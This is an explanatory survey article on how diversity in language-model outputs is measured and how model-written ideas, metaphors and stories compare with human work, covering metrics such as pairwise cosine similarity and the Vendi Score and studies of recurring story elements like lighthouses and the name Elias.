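# Homogenization of language-model ideas and creative writing compared with human work

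## What it means for a set of texts to be varied, and how it is measured

In research on language models, homogenization means that a set of outputs is more alike than a stated reference set, usually human work on the same task. The comparison is needed because the task itself can make responses similar. If ten students given the same brief produce product ideas as similar to one another as a chatbot's ten, the brief accounts for the similarity, not the model. Collective diversity is how much the items in a set differ from one another. Most of the research concerns chat assistants and short creative tasks, such as hundred-word stories, slogans, metaphors and unusual uses for a shoe. Homogenization matters to anyone who reads or selects from many such texts at once. It also matters for proposed AI systems, such as quantilizers, that would pick at random among the better plans suggested by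 an imitation of people.

### How a language model produces text

Stanford's teaching slides *Introduction to Large Language Models* describe a language model as something that assigns probabilities to sequences of words and generates text by sampling possible next words. The user supplies a prompt, and the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of one). The software then draws one token at random in proportion to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats until the answer is complete.

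Rios-Sialer (2026), in *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs*, represents a model's possible answers as a tree. Each node is the text so far, and each branch is a possible next token. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities along its path. A single answer is only one path, so it is weak evidence about the tree. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) notes that a researcher who takes one sample per prompt cannot separate the effect of the prompt from random variation between samples.

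Temperature is a setting that sharpens or flattens the probabilities before each draw. If the model gives the word $w$ a raw score $s(w)$, its probability at temperature $T$ takes the standard form covered in the University of Washington's *Large Language Models*, a 2026 lecture:

$$P_T(w)=\frac{e^{s(w)/T}}{\sum_{w'} e^{s(w')/T}}$$

Suppose only two words are possible, with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2 at temperature $T=1$. The likelier word's probability rises to 0.94 at $T=0.5$ and falls to 0.67 at $T=2$. Higher temperatures therefore produce more rare words, some of which make no sense. Temperature acts on one token at a time, so raising it can make the wording of a river metaphor stranger without changing the metaphor itself.

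Developers build a chat assistant in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to guess the next word across a very large body of text. A model with only this training, called a pretrained model, continues whatever text it receives. In post-training, developers use example answers, preferences or rewards to tune the model to behave as an assistant. Murthy, Ullman and Hu (2024), in *One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea*, describe two common ways of tuning on preferences, one using preferences from human crowdworkers and the other using preferences from an AI system. Developers can use those preferences to train a separate reward model, or train the assistant on them directly. Each preference is about the merits of particular answers, so tuning on them does not in itself reward answers that differ from run to run. Post-training is therefore a plausible cause when an assistant repeats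 itself, though not the only one. Rios-Sialer places a first homogenizing process in pretraining, where models amplify the patterns that dominate their data.

### One good text and many similar ones

Terwiesch, Meincke and colleagues (2026), in *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity*, compared product ideas from GPT-4 with ideas from business students. They treat quality and novelty as attributes of a single idea, similarity as an attribute of a pair, and diversity as an attribute of a set. Rating texts one at a time therefore cannot reveal homogenization. If every story in an anthology were replaced with a copy of the best one, the average rating would rise even though the anthology would no longer have any diversity.

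A group's ideas can become less varied without any member noticing a change in their own. *Echoes in AI* (2025), a study of plots in model-written stories, cites earlier work in which individuals' ideas were as diverse with a model's help as without it, but the group's ideas were significantly less diverse.

Variety of ideas and variety of wording come apart too. "Time is a river" and "the hours slide past like water under a bridge" share an idea and almost no words. "Time is a thief" and "time is a weaver" share most of their words and differ in the idea. *Sample What You Say* (2026), which trains models to sample from distributions that a prompt states, has a formula that makes the difference exact:

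$$\pi(x)=\sum_{y:\,\varphi(y)=x}P(y)$$

Let $y$ be a full response, $P(y)$ its probability, and $\varphi$ a rule that maps each response to an outcome $x$. The probability of $x$ is the sum of $P(y)$ over all responses that $\varphi$ maps to $x$. If the outcomes are ideas, a model can spread its probability over thousands of differently worded responses and still put nearly all of it on one idea, because many responses can express the same idea.

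Defining $\varphi$ is difficult because it requires deciding when two texts count as the same idea. The answer depends on how finely the texts are sorted. For example, a stream and a river could count as one idea or two. The benchmark NoveltyBench bases its rule on human judgments. According to *Creative Preference Optimization* (2025), the benchmark's creators annotated 1,100 pairs of answers for whether the two were functionally equivalent to a user, then trained a classifier on most of those judgments. The classifier sorts new answers into groups, and the score is the number of groups.

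Measures of wording avoid this problem. *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* (2024) compared many of them and found that a few are enough: how far a compression program can shrink the texts, how often long word sequences recur, and Self-BLEU, which scores how much each text overlaps with the others. *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (2026) uses the share of four-character sequences that two texts have in common. All of these measure form and are easy to reproduce.

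The choice of which text to measure can change a study's result. In *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate*, Dong and Yakura (2026) had people write metaphors in English, some without AI and some with a model that only polished and explained metaphors the writers had thought of themselves. The two pools of metaphors were about equally varied, with a difference in similarity score of 0.007, statistically indistinguishable from zero. When the researchers included the explanations in the measured text, the difference grew to 0.046 and was clearly significant. They interpret this to mean that the ideas stayed varied while the way they were expressed became more alike.

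Studies also differ in whose texts they pool. Some draw many samples from one model. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), for example, collected 50 answers per model to each of 100 open-ended queries. Others compare models, for instance by pairing a random answer from one with a random answer from another. Others collect texts from different people who use the same model, each with their own prompts, edits and taste.

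A result from one of these designs does not necessarily hold for the others. *Sixteen models, fewer than two voices* (2026) compares the first two. On short scenarios with no uniquely correct answer, sixteen reruns of a single model gave the equivalent of 1.43 distinct formulations, and sixteen different models gave 1.69. The true gap may be somewhat wider, since the reruns also varied the order of a list in the prompt. The link between model samples and what users write is less direct. In *Ex Ante Evaluation of AI-Induced Idea Diversity Collapse*, Azad and Baten (2026) estimate the risk to a population of users from model samples alone, but they acknowledge that expertise, editing and selective uptake also affect what people finally write.

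### Ten metaphors for time

Most studies measure variety with embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text, such that texts of similar meaning get similar lists. Cosine similarity scores how closely two embeddings $z_i$ and $z_j$ point the same way:

$$\cos(z_i,z_j)=\frac{z_i\cdot z_j}{\lVert z_i\rVert\,\lVert z_j\rVert}$$

The cosine similarity of two texts is 1 when their embedding vectors point in the same direction and near 0 when the texts are unrelated. In the data of Terwiesch and colleagues, an adjustable book holder and an adjustable laptop riser have similar embeddings, and the embedding of a strap for water bottles is far from both.

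An invented example shows how the measures behave. Ten people, or ten runs of a model, each write a metaphor for time. Eight choose a river, one a thief and one a weaver. Suppose that two metaphors with the same idea have a cosine similarity of 0.9, and two with different ideas 0.7. The 0.9 is an assumption, but the 0.7 is realistic. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) found that when two answers to one prompt expressed different ideas, their median similarity was 0.70 by one method and 0.72 by another.

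**Effective number of ideas.** Let $p_k$ be the share of the pool that uses idea $k$. The entropy of the shares, and the effective number that follows from it, are

$$H=-\sum_k p_k\ln p_k,\qquad N=e^{H}$$

Shares of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 give $H\approx0.64$ and $N\approx1.9$, so this invented pool is about as varied as one with two equally common ideas. Ten equally common metaphors would give $N=10$. Real pools can be as concentrated as the invented one. Schaeffer and colleagues found an effective number of 1.86 for fifteen models' metaphors for time, based on the 617 answers that committed to a single metaphor.

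The number depends on how finely the labeler sorts ideas, and it doesn't measure how different the ideas are from one another. It also doesn't show the shape of the distribution. Schaeffer and colleagues note that a value near two can come from two ideas of similar frequency or from one dominant idea and a tail of rare ones, so the share of the most common idea should be reported with it.

**Mean pairwise cosine similarity.** This is the commonest score. For $n$ texts it averages over every pair:

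$$\frac{2}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i<j}\cos(z_i,z_j)$$

Suppose eight of ten metaphors are about rivers and the other two each use a different idea. Of the 45 possible pairs, 28 share the river idea and have a similarity of 0.9, while the other 17 have a similarity of 0.7. The mean is $(28\times0.9+17\times0.7)/45\approx0.82$, compared with 0.70 for ten different ideas. The effective number of ideas has fallen from ten to fewer than two, but the score has changed by only 0.12, because answers to the same prompt share a topic and register even when their ideas differ. This is the source of the dispute over whether a threshold such as 0.8 marks real convergence. The mean also hides how the answers are distributed, since mild rephrasings of one idea can produce the same mean as a dominant idea with a few outliers.

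**Similarity to the centroid.** Here each text meets the average of all the others, $c_{-i}$, instead of each of them in turn:

$$\frac1n\sum_i\cos(z_i,c_{-i})$$

Dong and Yakura measure each text's similarity to the centroid, which is the average of all the texts in the pool. Averaging cancels much of what is peculiar to individual texts, so these scores are higher than pairwise scores and the two are not interchangeable. If the pool splits into two clusters, the centroid falls between them, where there may be no texts.

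**Minimum spanning tree length.** Take the distance between two texts as one minus their cosine similarity. Connect all the texts with $n-1$ links so that the total distance is as small as possible, and divide by the number of links:

$$\frac{1}{n-1}\min_{\text{trees}}\sum_{(i,j)\in\text{tree}}\bigl(1-\cos(z_i,z_j)\bigr)$$

Seven short links of 0.1 connect the eight river texts, and one link of 0.3 each connects the thief and the weaver, for a mean of 0.14. Ten texts with ten different ideas would have a mean of 0.30. Each extra idea adds one long link to the tree no matter how many texts share it, so the measure responds to rare ideas but barely to how dominant the common one is. The mean link also tends to shrink as a pool grows and its texts get closer together, which makes pools of different sizes hard to compare.

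**Vendi Score.** This applies the entropy formula to embeddings and needs no idea labels. Put all the pairwise similarities in a table, divide it by $n$, and take its eigenvalues $\lambda_r$, which record how much of the pool lies along each independent direction:

$$\exp\Bigl(-\sum_r\lambda_r\ln\lambda_r\Bigr)$$

*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) gives the score's range, from 1 if all the outputs are identical to the size of the pool if all are unrelated. *Creative Generation via Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) prefers the score over mean pairwise distance because it accounts for correlations across the whole set. The score depends on the embedding model, so *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026) compares systems only when the same embedding model is used for all of them. In the example, ten different metaphors score only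 3.2 because their shared topic makes all the embeddings point in roughly the same direction, so the score is not a count of distinct ideas, though people often read it as one.

The same assumptions give these values for four pools of ten.

| Pool | Effective number of ideas | Mean pairwise similarity | Similarity to centroid | Mean tree link | Vendi Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten different ideas | 10 | 0.70 | 0.82 | 0.30 | 3.2 |
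| Five rivers, five thieves | 2.0 | 0.79 | 0.88 | 0.12 | 2.2 |
| Eight rivers, a thief, a weaver | 1.9 | 0.82 | 0.90 | 0.14 | 2.1 |
| Ten rivers | 1.0 | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.10 | 1.6 |

The order of the two middle rows depends on the measure. The pool with a thief and a weaver is more varied by tree length because it contains three ideas, but the pool split evenly between two ideas is more varied by every other measure in the table. Neither ranking is wrong, so reporting only one score means choosing one ranking over the other.

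**Total variation distance.** None of these scores depends on which ideas a pool contains. Swap the labels, so that eight metaphors are thieves and one is a river, and the effective number stays at 1.9. Total variation distance compares the shares $p$ in one pool with the shares $q$ in another:

$$TV(p,q)=\frac12\sum_k|p_k-q_k|$$

This distance runs from 0, when two pools have identical shares of each idea, to 1, when they have no idea in common. Between the eight-river pool and the eight-thief pool it is 0.7. It measures how much two pools differ but not which is more varied, so a model with more variety than people would also have a distance above 0 from them. It also treats a river and a stream, if they are labeled separately, as no more alike than a river and a thief.

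Most of these formulas rely on the assumption that cosine similarity tracks what readers mean by similar. Schaeffer and colleagues review the evidence for this and find it thin. In one earlier test, cosine similarity was the best automatic measure of varied content, but it did worse than human raters, and part of its success came from differences in form. As a partial check, Terwiesch and colleagues had a model rephrase all 400 of their human and AI ideas so that style no longer separated them. Between 80 and 90 percent of the gap in similarity remained, so at least for these ideas, the score mostly reflected content.

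### A fair human reference

Time as a river is one of the oldest human metaphors. If many of a model's answers use it, that may reflect a collapse in variety, or the answers may simply match what people write. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that telling which requires human answers to the same prompt.

Azad and Baten build the human answers into the score. Let $\kappa$ be the average overlap between two texts from the same pool, on a scale from 0 to 1. Their human-relative diversity ratio is

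$$\rho=\frac{1-\kappa_{\text{model}}}{1-\kappa_{\text{human}}}$$

A $\rho$ of 1 or more means that the model's samples overlap no more than people's do. If people had written the ten different metaphors and a model had written the eight-river pool, $\rho$ would be 0.59 with overlap measured by embeddings and 0.38 with overlap defined as sharing an idea. But embeddings can also give the lower value. When Azad and Baten asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 for unusual uses of everyday objects, they got about 0.31 from embeddings and 0.72 from a count of shared uses.

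The ratio is a fair comparison only to the extent that people and the model get the same instructions and write at similar length. Some scores change with length alone. The survey *Evaluation of Text Generation* (2020) explains, for example, that the share of different words in a text drops as the text grows. Terwiesch and colleagues came close to meeting both requirements. They gave the same prompt to the students and to GPT-4 in its basic condition, and the texts averaged 63 and 69 words.

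The effective number also depends on pool size, because ten answers cannot yield an effective number above ten and small samples miss rare ideas. The pairwise average varies much less with pool size. In Azad and Baten's study, it changed by at most about a tenth of a percent between 40 and 50 model samples. They still draw equal numbers of human and model answers. For the human answers, they pick a participant first and then one of that person's answers, because 109 people had supplied 3,047 uses and the most prolific would otherwise have dominated. They keep exact duplicates because the human reference should reflect people repeating each other.

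Even two human samples differ by chance, and researchers need to measure by how much. In *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge*, Yang, Wenger and So (2026) measure coverage, the share of human answers with a close counterpart in a sample. They split their human answers in two and compare the model's coverage with that of the second half. *LLM Analysis of 150+ Years of German Parliamentary Debates on Migration* (2025), a study from another field, shows why a human baseline is useful. The total variation distance between models' and people's fine-grained labels was 0.49, only slightly more than the 0.45 between two groups of people.

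The result also depends on which people the model is compared with. In Dong and Yakura's experiment, non-native English writers working without AI produced a more varied pool of texts than native writers did, so the same model would fall further short of the non-native writers.

The answers in a human baseline also have to come from people. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small pilot with crowdsourced answers, but suspected that a language model had written most of them and didn't use them as a baseline. Terwiesch and colleagues cite estimates from audits that put AI contamination on the survey platform Prolific at around 4 percent or less, so the problem probably varies a great deal with platform and task. Undetected AI answers would most likely make the human pool look more uniform and the model's shortfall in variety look smaller.

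One way to keep AI-generated answers out of the human sample is to use old data. Terwiesch and colleagues took their student ideas from a 2021 course, before chatbots were common. *We're Different, We're the Same* (2025) instead collected new answers and compared their variability with that in earlier studies. The new answers were slightly more varied on two of three creativity tests and slightly less varied on the third. This result is reassuring, but the comparison would not detect a modest amount of AI use.

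### A crowd, or one person asked again

Studies usually compare many samples from one model with one answer each from many people. But a model is in some sense a single source, and one person asked the same question many times would also repeat themselves. The right comparison depends on the purpose. If the model is meant to replace a crowd, as in a brainstorm or a simulated survey, its samples should be compared with answers from many people. If the claim is that models are unusually repetitive authors, it is fairer to compare them with repeated answers from one person, which few creative studies have collected.

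Murthy and colleagues took both kinds of variation into account, using data from an earlier experiment in which people chose which of 88 color chips they most associated with a word. Each person answered twice for each of 199 words. The two answers from one person were on average closer together than answers from different people, so people held different associations rather than all drawing from the same distribution.

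The researchers averaged the gap between each real or simulated person's internal variation and the variation across the population. The human average was 15.82. They then simulated 150 people with small open models, using either personas (short descriptions of a person to imitate) or higher temperatures, and sampled two answers for each word. No model reached the human average. The models had about seven billion parameters and date from 2023 and 2024, so the results are weak evidence about current systems, but the same design can be used to test those systems.

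More recent work finds the same kind of shortfall in survey answers. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) ran GPT-5-mini repeatedly on the same persona. After allowing for what the persona could predict, the answers varied only 12 percent as much as those of real people, ranging from 4.5 percent for life satisfaction to 31.5 percent for loyalty towards leaders. *CogGym* (2026), which compares human and machine cognition, distinguishes how much a model's own answers vary over repeated runs from the model's stated prediction of how people's answers would spread. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the prediction was closer to the human spread than the variation across runs was in the vast majority of experiments. A model may thus have usable information about human variety that does not appear in its samples.

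Repeated sampling has no exact human counterpart. A person asked again remembers the last answer and can avoid it, while a model in a fresh session has no access to its earlier answers. A model that writes a long list in one session does have access to its earlier ideas, and when Terwiesch and colleagues instead asked for one idea per independent session, diversity fell sharply. A study therefore has to report how it drew its samples as well as how many it drew.

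More disagreement does not always make simulated answers more like human ones. In a second task, Murthy and colleagues asked which of two things is more similar to a third, such as whether a whale or a penguin is more like a finch. The simulated people disagreed with one another about as often as real people do, or more often. But the real answers fell into groups, as if people held several distinct concepts of the same word, while the simulated answers mostly did not form groups and their disagreement was largely noise.

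## Stories written by language models

Stories can resemble one another at three levels. The smallest is the stock element, such as a name, job or place that recurs across stories. The next is the plot event, such as a policeman giving directions, which two writers can describe in different words. The largest is the whole narrative, including its theme, the order of its events and its outcome. Similarity at one level doesn't imply similarity at another. Replacing an overused name, for example, would not make stories differ in plot if every hero still learned the same lesson by the same steps. Researchers have found that models writing alone produce more uniform fiction than humans do at all three levels, though the studies used different methods and human references of uneven quality.

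### Names, jobs and lighthouses

Hamilton and Mimno (2026), in *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, collected 20,000 stories from four models by sending each one five near-identical requests, such as "Write a story" and "Please tell a story", a thousand times each. Three were small commercial models (Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, OpenAI's GPT-5.4-Mini and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5), and the fourth was OLMo 7B Thinking, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. The researchers used another model to extract first names, occupations and settings from the stories, then applied a statistical cutoff to separate the most common from the rest.

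Eleven words passed the cutoff: the names Elias, Mara and Elara, the jobs keeper, clockmaker, baker, fisherman, librarian, mayor and conductor, and one setting, the lighthouse. At least one appears in 88.3 percent of the stories. "Lighthouse" appears in 51.2 percent and "keeper" in 48.1 percent, and 56 percent of Claude's stories are titled "The Lighthouse Keeper's Secret". *Why Do Chatbots Keep Telling Stories About Someone Named 'Elias Thorne'?* (Dellinger, 2026) credits the software engineer Daniel May with first spotting the recurring name.

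The models differ greatly in the names they use, which the pooled figures don't show. Mara occurs 10,718 times per million words in GPT's stories and less than once in Gemini's. Elias occurs 10,752 times per million words in Gemini's stories and about nine times in Claude's, while Elara appears mainly in OLMo's. The word "lighthouse" is common in all four models' stories, occurring 1,328 times per million words even in GPT's, where it is rarest.

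The models may be copying stories that people write. To test this, Hamilton and Mimno searched for the eleven words in writing that a model could have learned them from. They searched 2,700 English novels published between 2007 and 2021 and amateur stories from the Reddit forum WritingPrompts, where users write stories from premises that others post. Because OLMo's developers release its training data, the researchers could also search the roughly 3.9 billion documents from its pretraining and the 78,958 stories in its post-training data. They trained a classifier to separate fiction from other text. The table gives occurrences per million words for five of the eleven.

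| Word | Model stories | Published novels | Pretraining fiction | Post-training fiction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elias | 2,428 | 2.7 | 4.0 | 52.7 |
| Mara | 5,200 | 3.9 | 8.7 | 21.7 |
| Elara | 1,221 | 0.0 | 1.2 | 108 |
| keeper | 1,495 | 7.2 | 14.7 | 10.0 |
| lighthouse | 3,005 | 5.5 | 4.6 | 10.1 |

The models' rates are far higher than those in any source. On Reddit, 235 of 272,600 stories contain the word "lighthouse", fewer than one in a thousand. The post-training stories have the highest rates for the three names, but only 3.8 percent of them contain any of the eleven words. That share rises over the stages of post-training, from 3.0 percent of the stories used as example answers to 8.0 percent in the preference data and 10.9 percent in the data for reinforcement learning (training on rewards).

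If a chat assistant wrote each kind of story as often as people do, a lighthouse would appear in perhaps one story in a thousand, rather than one in two. Hamilton and Mimno conclude that models do not simply mimic the dominant patterns in their training data. They suspect, but did not test, that post-training favors the safest examples available. Much of OLMo's post-training fiction is fan fiction about existing characters, and some of it is crude or sexual, whereas stories about lighthouse keepers are inoffensive and raise no copyright concerns.

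Hamilton and Mimno chose the eleven words because the models use them so often, which explains some of the words' relative rarity in other stories. A fairer test would also extract the favorite words of human stories in the same way and count how many stories contain them. The human and training stories were also mostly written for more specific requests. Much of the post-training fiction responds to requests such as fan fiction about a cartoon, which give little reason to include a lighthouse. The relevant figure is how often a lighthouse appears in response to a request as bare as "Write a story". If lighthouses are common in the few training examples of that kind, the models may be imitating them faithfully.

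### Plot events

In Franz Kafka's very short story *Give It Up*, a man hurrying to the station asks a policeman the way. The policeman tells him to give it up and turns his back. *Echoes in AI* collected 100 continuations that GPT-4 wrote from the opening of this story. In 50 of them the policeman tells the man to take the second left, and in 18 he tells him to take the second right. Sixteen mention a bakery as a landmark. None of the continuations resembles Kafka's ending. A reader who saw only one continuation would have no reason to find it repetitive.

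To measure this kind of repetition, the researchers cut a finished story into short segments. They give a model the first segment and have it continue the story several times, then do the same with the first two segments, the first three and so on. GPT-4 checks each continuation for an event similar to the one in a later segment of the original, ignoring names and specific objects. The researchers call a match an echo. Let $s_i$ be the $i$-th segment, let $C_j^k$ be the $k$-th of $K$ continuations from the first $j$ segments, and let $a$ be 1 if the continuation contains a similar event and 0 otherwise. The echo rate, and the score that the researchers call *Sui Generis* (Latin for "of its own kind"), are

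$$p_{i,j}\approx\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}a(s_i,C_j^k),\qquad SG_i=\frac{-\sum_{j=1}^{i-1}\lambda^j\ln p_{i,j}}{\sum_{j=1}^{i-1}\lambda^j}$$

A high score means that the event rarely recurs in the continuations. The constant $\lambda$ is below 1, so repeats count for more when they come from short openings. In one GPT-4 story, police in 1989 find a 2016 Toyota wrapped around a lamp post. Given only the first two segments, continuations often put an unconscious driver in the car, which greatly lowers that event's score. A later visit to a physicist's laboratory recurs only when the model is given much more of the story, so its score drops less.

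An event that appears in half of all continuations scores 0.69, and one that appears in only one of 20 scores 3.0. The logarithm is undefined for an event that never appears, but the researchers' worked example seems to give such events 13.82, the score for a probability of one in a million. A story's average therefore depends mostly on how many of its events appear in none of the continuations.

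The researchers scored 100 human stories, drawn from Reddit and from Wikipedia summaries of television episodes, and stories that GPT-4 and LLaMA-3 wrote from the same prompts. The human stories scored significantly higher on both datasets. Even some of the dullest human plots scored far higher than the dullest model plots. The researchers' examples of banal stories include a person's story about two anarchists who engineer worldwide riots, which scored 4.65, and a GPT-4 story in which hell is a survival game, which scored 0.20. A score of 0.20 corresponds to events that recur in about four out of five continuations.

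The researchers also tried to make one GPT-4 story as distinctive as possible by generating 100 candidates for each segment and keeping the highest-scoring one. They then scored the story against 100 continuations per opening instead of 20. It got 3.8, while the human story for the same prompt got 10.2. If the value for events that never recur was again 13.82, at least 60 percent of the weighted comparisons for the human story had no echo, compared with at most 28 percent for the GPT-4 story.

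The method depends on GPT-4's judgment of what counts as a similar event. On 20 pairs of plot segments, that judgment had a rank correlation of 0.85 with the average judgment of four people, compared with 0.50 for cosine similarity between embeddings and 0.07 for a measure based on text compression. Twenty pairs is a small sample, but other evidence also suggests that embeddings measure plot similarity poorly. In *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026), human raters scored sets of five stories for variety, and cosine distance matched their rankings less well than the paper's own diversity score. However, the raters may have given some sets lower variety scores because the individual stories were poor.

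The *Sui Generis* score has a more serious limitation as a measure of homogenization, because all the continuations come from models. Jojic, who co-wrote the study, writes in *Echoes in GenAI generations* that the result places human writing in the tails of the distribution of what models generate. Human stories are therefore unlikely as model output, but they could still closely resemble one another. If a hundred people had continued Kafka's opening, many might also have sent the man left. The score would not reveal this, because it never compares one human story with another.

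The researchers found that events in one model's stories also recur in the other model's continuations, so comparing each story with continuations by the model that wrote it can't fully explain why model stories score low. Some of the predictability also comes from the prompt. Prompts that led to low-scoring stories from GPT-4 tended to do the same with people, with a correlation of 0.48.

### Whole narratives

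*Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (Thennal D K and Hatzel, 2026) compares human stories with one another using triplets. A judge reads a reference story and two candidates, all written for the same prompt, and decides which candidate is closer to the reference in theme, events and outcome. Judges therefore don't have to score similarity numerically. Human judges are instructed to disregard style, names, length and concrete setting, so two stories should not count as similar just because both feature a lighthouse.

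The human stories come from WritingPrompts. The researchers chose 44 prompts, each with two human stories of 200 to 300 words posted within 15 minutes of each other, so the second writer was unlikely to be reacting to the first. Ten models each wrote two stories per prompt. The models include large commercial systems such as Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2, open models of about 30 billion parameters, and three training stages of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model. With people as an eleventh source, the design yields 53,240 triplets.

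There were too many comparisons for human judges, so the researchers had GPT-5 summarize each story's theme, events and outcome, and turned the summaries into embeddings. They counted the candidate with the higher cosine similarity to the reference story as the closer one. Self-similarity is how often a candidate from the same source as the reference is closer than a candidate from another source. It would be 50 percent if the source made no difference. It is between 80 and 90 percent for most of the commercial and 30-billion-parameter models, 73.9 percent for Kimi K2.5, and 30.8 percent for people.

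When the reference is a person's story, another person's story is a closer match than a model's story less than 50 percent of the time. This can happen if human stories spread out in many directions around a common center and model stories sit near that center, because the center is nearer to most human stories than they are to one another. Thennal D K and Hatzel interpret their results similarly, describing the largest models as converging on a generic "mean" narrative. But when the reference is a model's story, a human story is the closer match only 9.2 to 16.8 percent of the time.

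People also judged 100 of the triplets. One annotator in India and one in Nigeria read each triplet, and the two agreed 86 percent of the time. The embedding method's judgments matched theirs 82 percent of the time. The table covers the 64 triplets in which a preference is relevant to the question.

| Reference story by | Candidates by | Triplets | Closer candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model | Same model, a person | 7 | Same model, 100% |
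| A model | Different model, a person | 28 | Different model, 91.1% |
| A model | Same model, different model | 18 | Same model, 88.9% |
| A person | Another person, a model | 11 | The model, 72.7% |

The human judgments agree with the automated ones in every row, but the evidence is stronger in some rows than in others. In the last row, the model's story won eight of eleven triplets, and fair coin flips would produce a result at least that lopsided about one time in nine. The automated version of this comparison covers 880 triplets, although they come from only 44 prompts. The evidence in the second row is much stronger, with 51 of 56 human judgments going the same way.

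The researchers also compared triplets in which each story came from a different prompt. The human candidate was then closer to the model's story more often, up to 31.9 percent of the time, but still less often than the model candidate. So some of the shape that models' stories share does not depend on the premise. Raising the temperature or asking for a story as different as possible did little to remove it.

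### Bare prompts and small models

Anyone told only to "write a story" might write something familiar, and most people who use a model for fiction probably tell it more about what they want. Hamilton and Mimno say they found similar behavior with more complex prompts, but give no figures. Thennal D K and Hatzel's study uses more specific premises, though the stories are only a page long.

In *StoryScope*, Russell, Rajendhran and colleagues (2026) tested much more detailed prompts. They took 10,272 short stories from published books, had a model infer a writing prompt from each, and gave the prompts to five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The stories averaged about 4,750 words. To compare them, the researchers had GPT-5.1 read outlines of 600 stories and propose multiple-choice questions about how they were told, such as whether the narrator explains the theme or how often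 the story jumps in time. Another model then answered the final 304 questions for all 61,608 stories.

Human stories differed more from one another. On average, they lay 33.2 units from the center of their own group in the space of answers, about a fifth farther than the 27.4 for a model's stories. The study also shows which features the models' stories tend to share. Of the model stories, 79 percent have no subplots, compared with 57 percent of the human ones. Narrators spell out the theme in 77 percent of model stories and 52 percent of human stories, and 81 percent of model stories convey emotion mainly through bodily sensation, compared with 38 percent of human stories. *CASPER in the Machine* (2026), which compares characters across eight models, also found that models' characters are more likely than human writers' to change over the course of a story and to stand for something beyond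 themselves.

A gap of one-fifth is modest compared with a lighthouse appearing in half of the stories. Prompts may explain some of the difference, since a detailed premise leaves a model less to fill in with defaults, but how much cannot be measured from these studies because they share no common scale. The questions in *StoryScope* came from a search for differences between sources, so they may exaggerate some contrasts.

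Russell and colleagues also measured how rare each story was by its distance from its nearest neighbors. The human version was the rarest of the six for 57.8 percent of prompts, compared with 16.7 percent expected by chance. This is weaker evidence that human stories are more varied than it looks, because models wrote five out of every six stories in the collection. If human stories differ from model stories as a group, they will have fewer near neighbors even if they are no more varied among themselves. The distances from each group's own center do not have this problem.

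Larger models do not necessarily write more varied stories, at least among models available up to spring 2026. Hamilton and Mimno used small models to save money, and say that larger models in the same families write similarly. In Thennal D K and Hatzel's data, a small OLMo model early in post-training has the lowest self-similarity, 62.6 percent, and nearly all of the larger systems are above 80 percent.

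### Which human writers

Editors or readers had filtered most of the human stories in these studies. Thennal D K and Hatzel required stories to have at least 100 upvotes on Reddit, and Russell and colleagues drew on published books. The model stories were mostly first attempts. If editors and readers favor the unusual, this filtering makes human writing look more varied than it is.

In *Narrative Flattening*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) used three sets of human stories, filtered to different degrees. The first is 3,023 stories from *The New Yorker*, published between 1945 and 2019. The second is 230 stories from *Tell Me A Story*, a collection by 28 writers who worked from prompts in organized workshops. The third is 100 stories from StoryStar, a website where anyone can publish. The researchers cut each story at four points, from 40 to 90 percent of the way through, and had an OLMo model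 with 32 billion parameters write the rest five times. They compared each continuation with the human author's ending.

They measured theme, emotion and style. For theme, they computed the distance in meaning between each sentence and the next, then divided the standard deviation of those distances by their mean. The result is high when a story stays on one subject and then jumps to another, and low when its meaning shifts by a similar amount with each sentence. For emotion, a classifier labeled each sentence. For style, they used embeddings designed to capture how a text is written, not what it is about.

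On *New Yorker* stories, the fully trained model moved through its themes more evenly than the human authors (0.081 against 0.105). The share of sentences expressing conflict, surprise or curiosity fell from about 41 to about 20 percent, while the share of neutral sentences rose from 29 to 45 percent. The variance in style between stories was about half the human level.

The first two of these results concern variation within a single story rather than homogenization across stories. Stories that are all evenly paced and emotionally muted could still have very different plots. The evidence for homogenization comes from the style variance and from a comparison of the three collections. In the human writing, the average share of conflict, surprise and curiosity differed by 17.8 percentage points between the most and least charged collections. In the model's continuations of the same stories,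 it differed by 3.3 points. The difference in style between collections also almost disappeared. The model thus wrote endings in much the same manner for *New Yorker* and StoryStar openings, even though it was given at least 40 percent of each story.

The size of the gap depended on which human stories were used for comparison. The model's share of emotionally charged sentences was about 21 points below the human share for *The New Yorker*, but only about 7 points below for *Tell Me A Story* and 6 for StoryStar, which are both collections of amateur writing. *The New Yorker* is also an unusually demanding standard for variety of style, because its stories span seventy-five years and several generations of writers.

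Li and colleagues repeated the test at four stages of the model's training. The pretrained model's style variance between stories was about six times the human level, and 47 percent of its sentences expressed conflict, compared with about 20 percent for people. Training on example answers reduced the style variance to 0.84 times the human level, and training on preferences reduced it to about half. By the final stage, 7.5 percent of sentences expressed conflict. By the paper's own figures, the final model was therefore closer to people on conflict than the pretrained one (about 12 points below the human level, compared with 27 above), although the researchers describe it as further away on each emotional marker. The pretrained model also received the story without an instruction, so prompting may account for some of the change between it and the next stage.

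### One model and many people

All of these studies compare each model with many human writers, so high similarity among a model's stories does not by itself show that the model is more repetitive than a single human writer.

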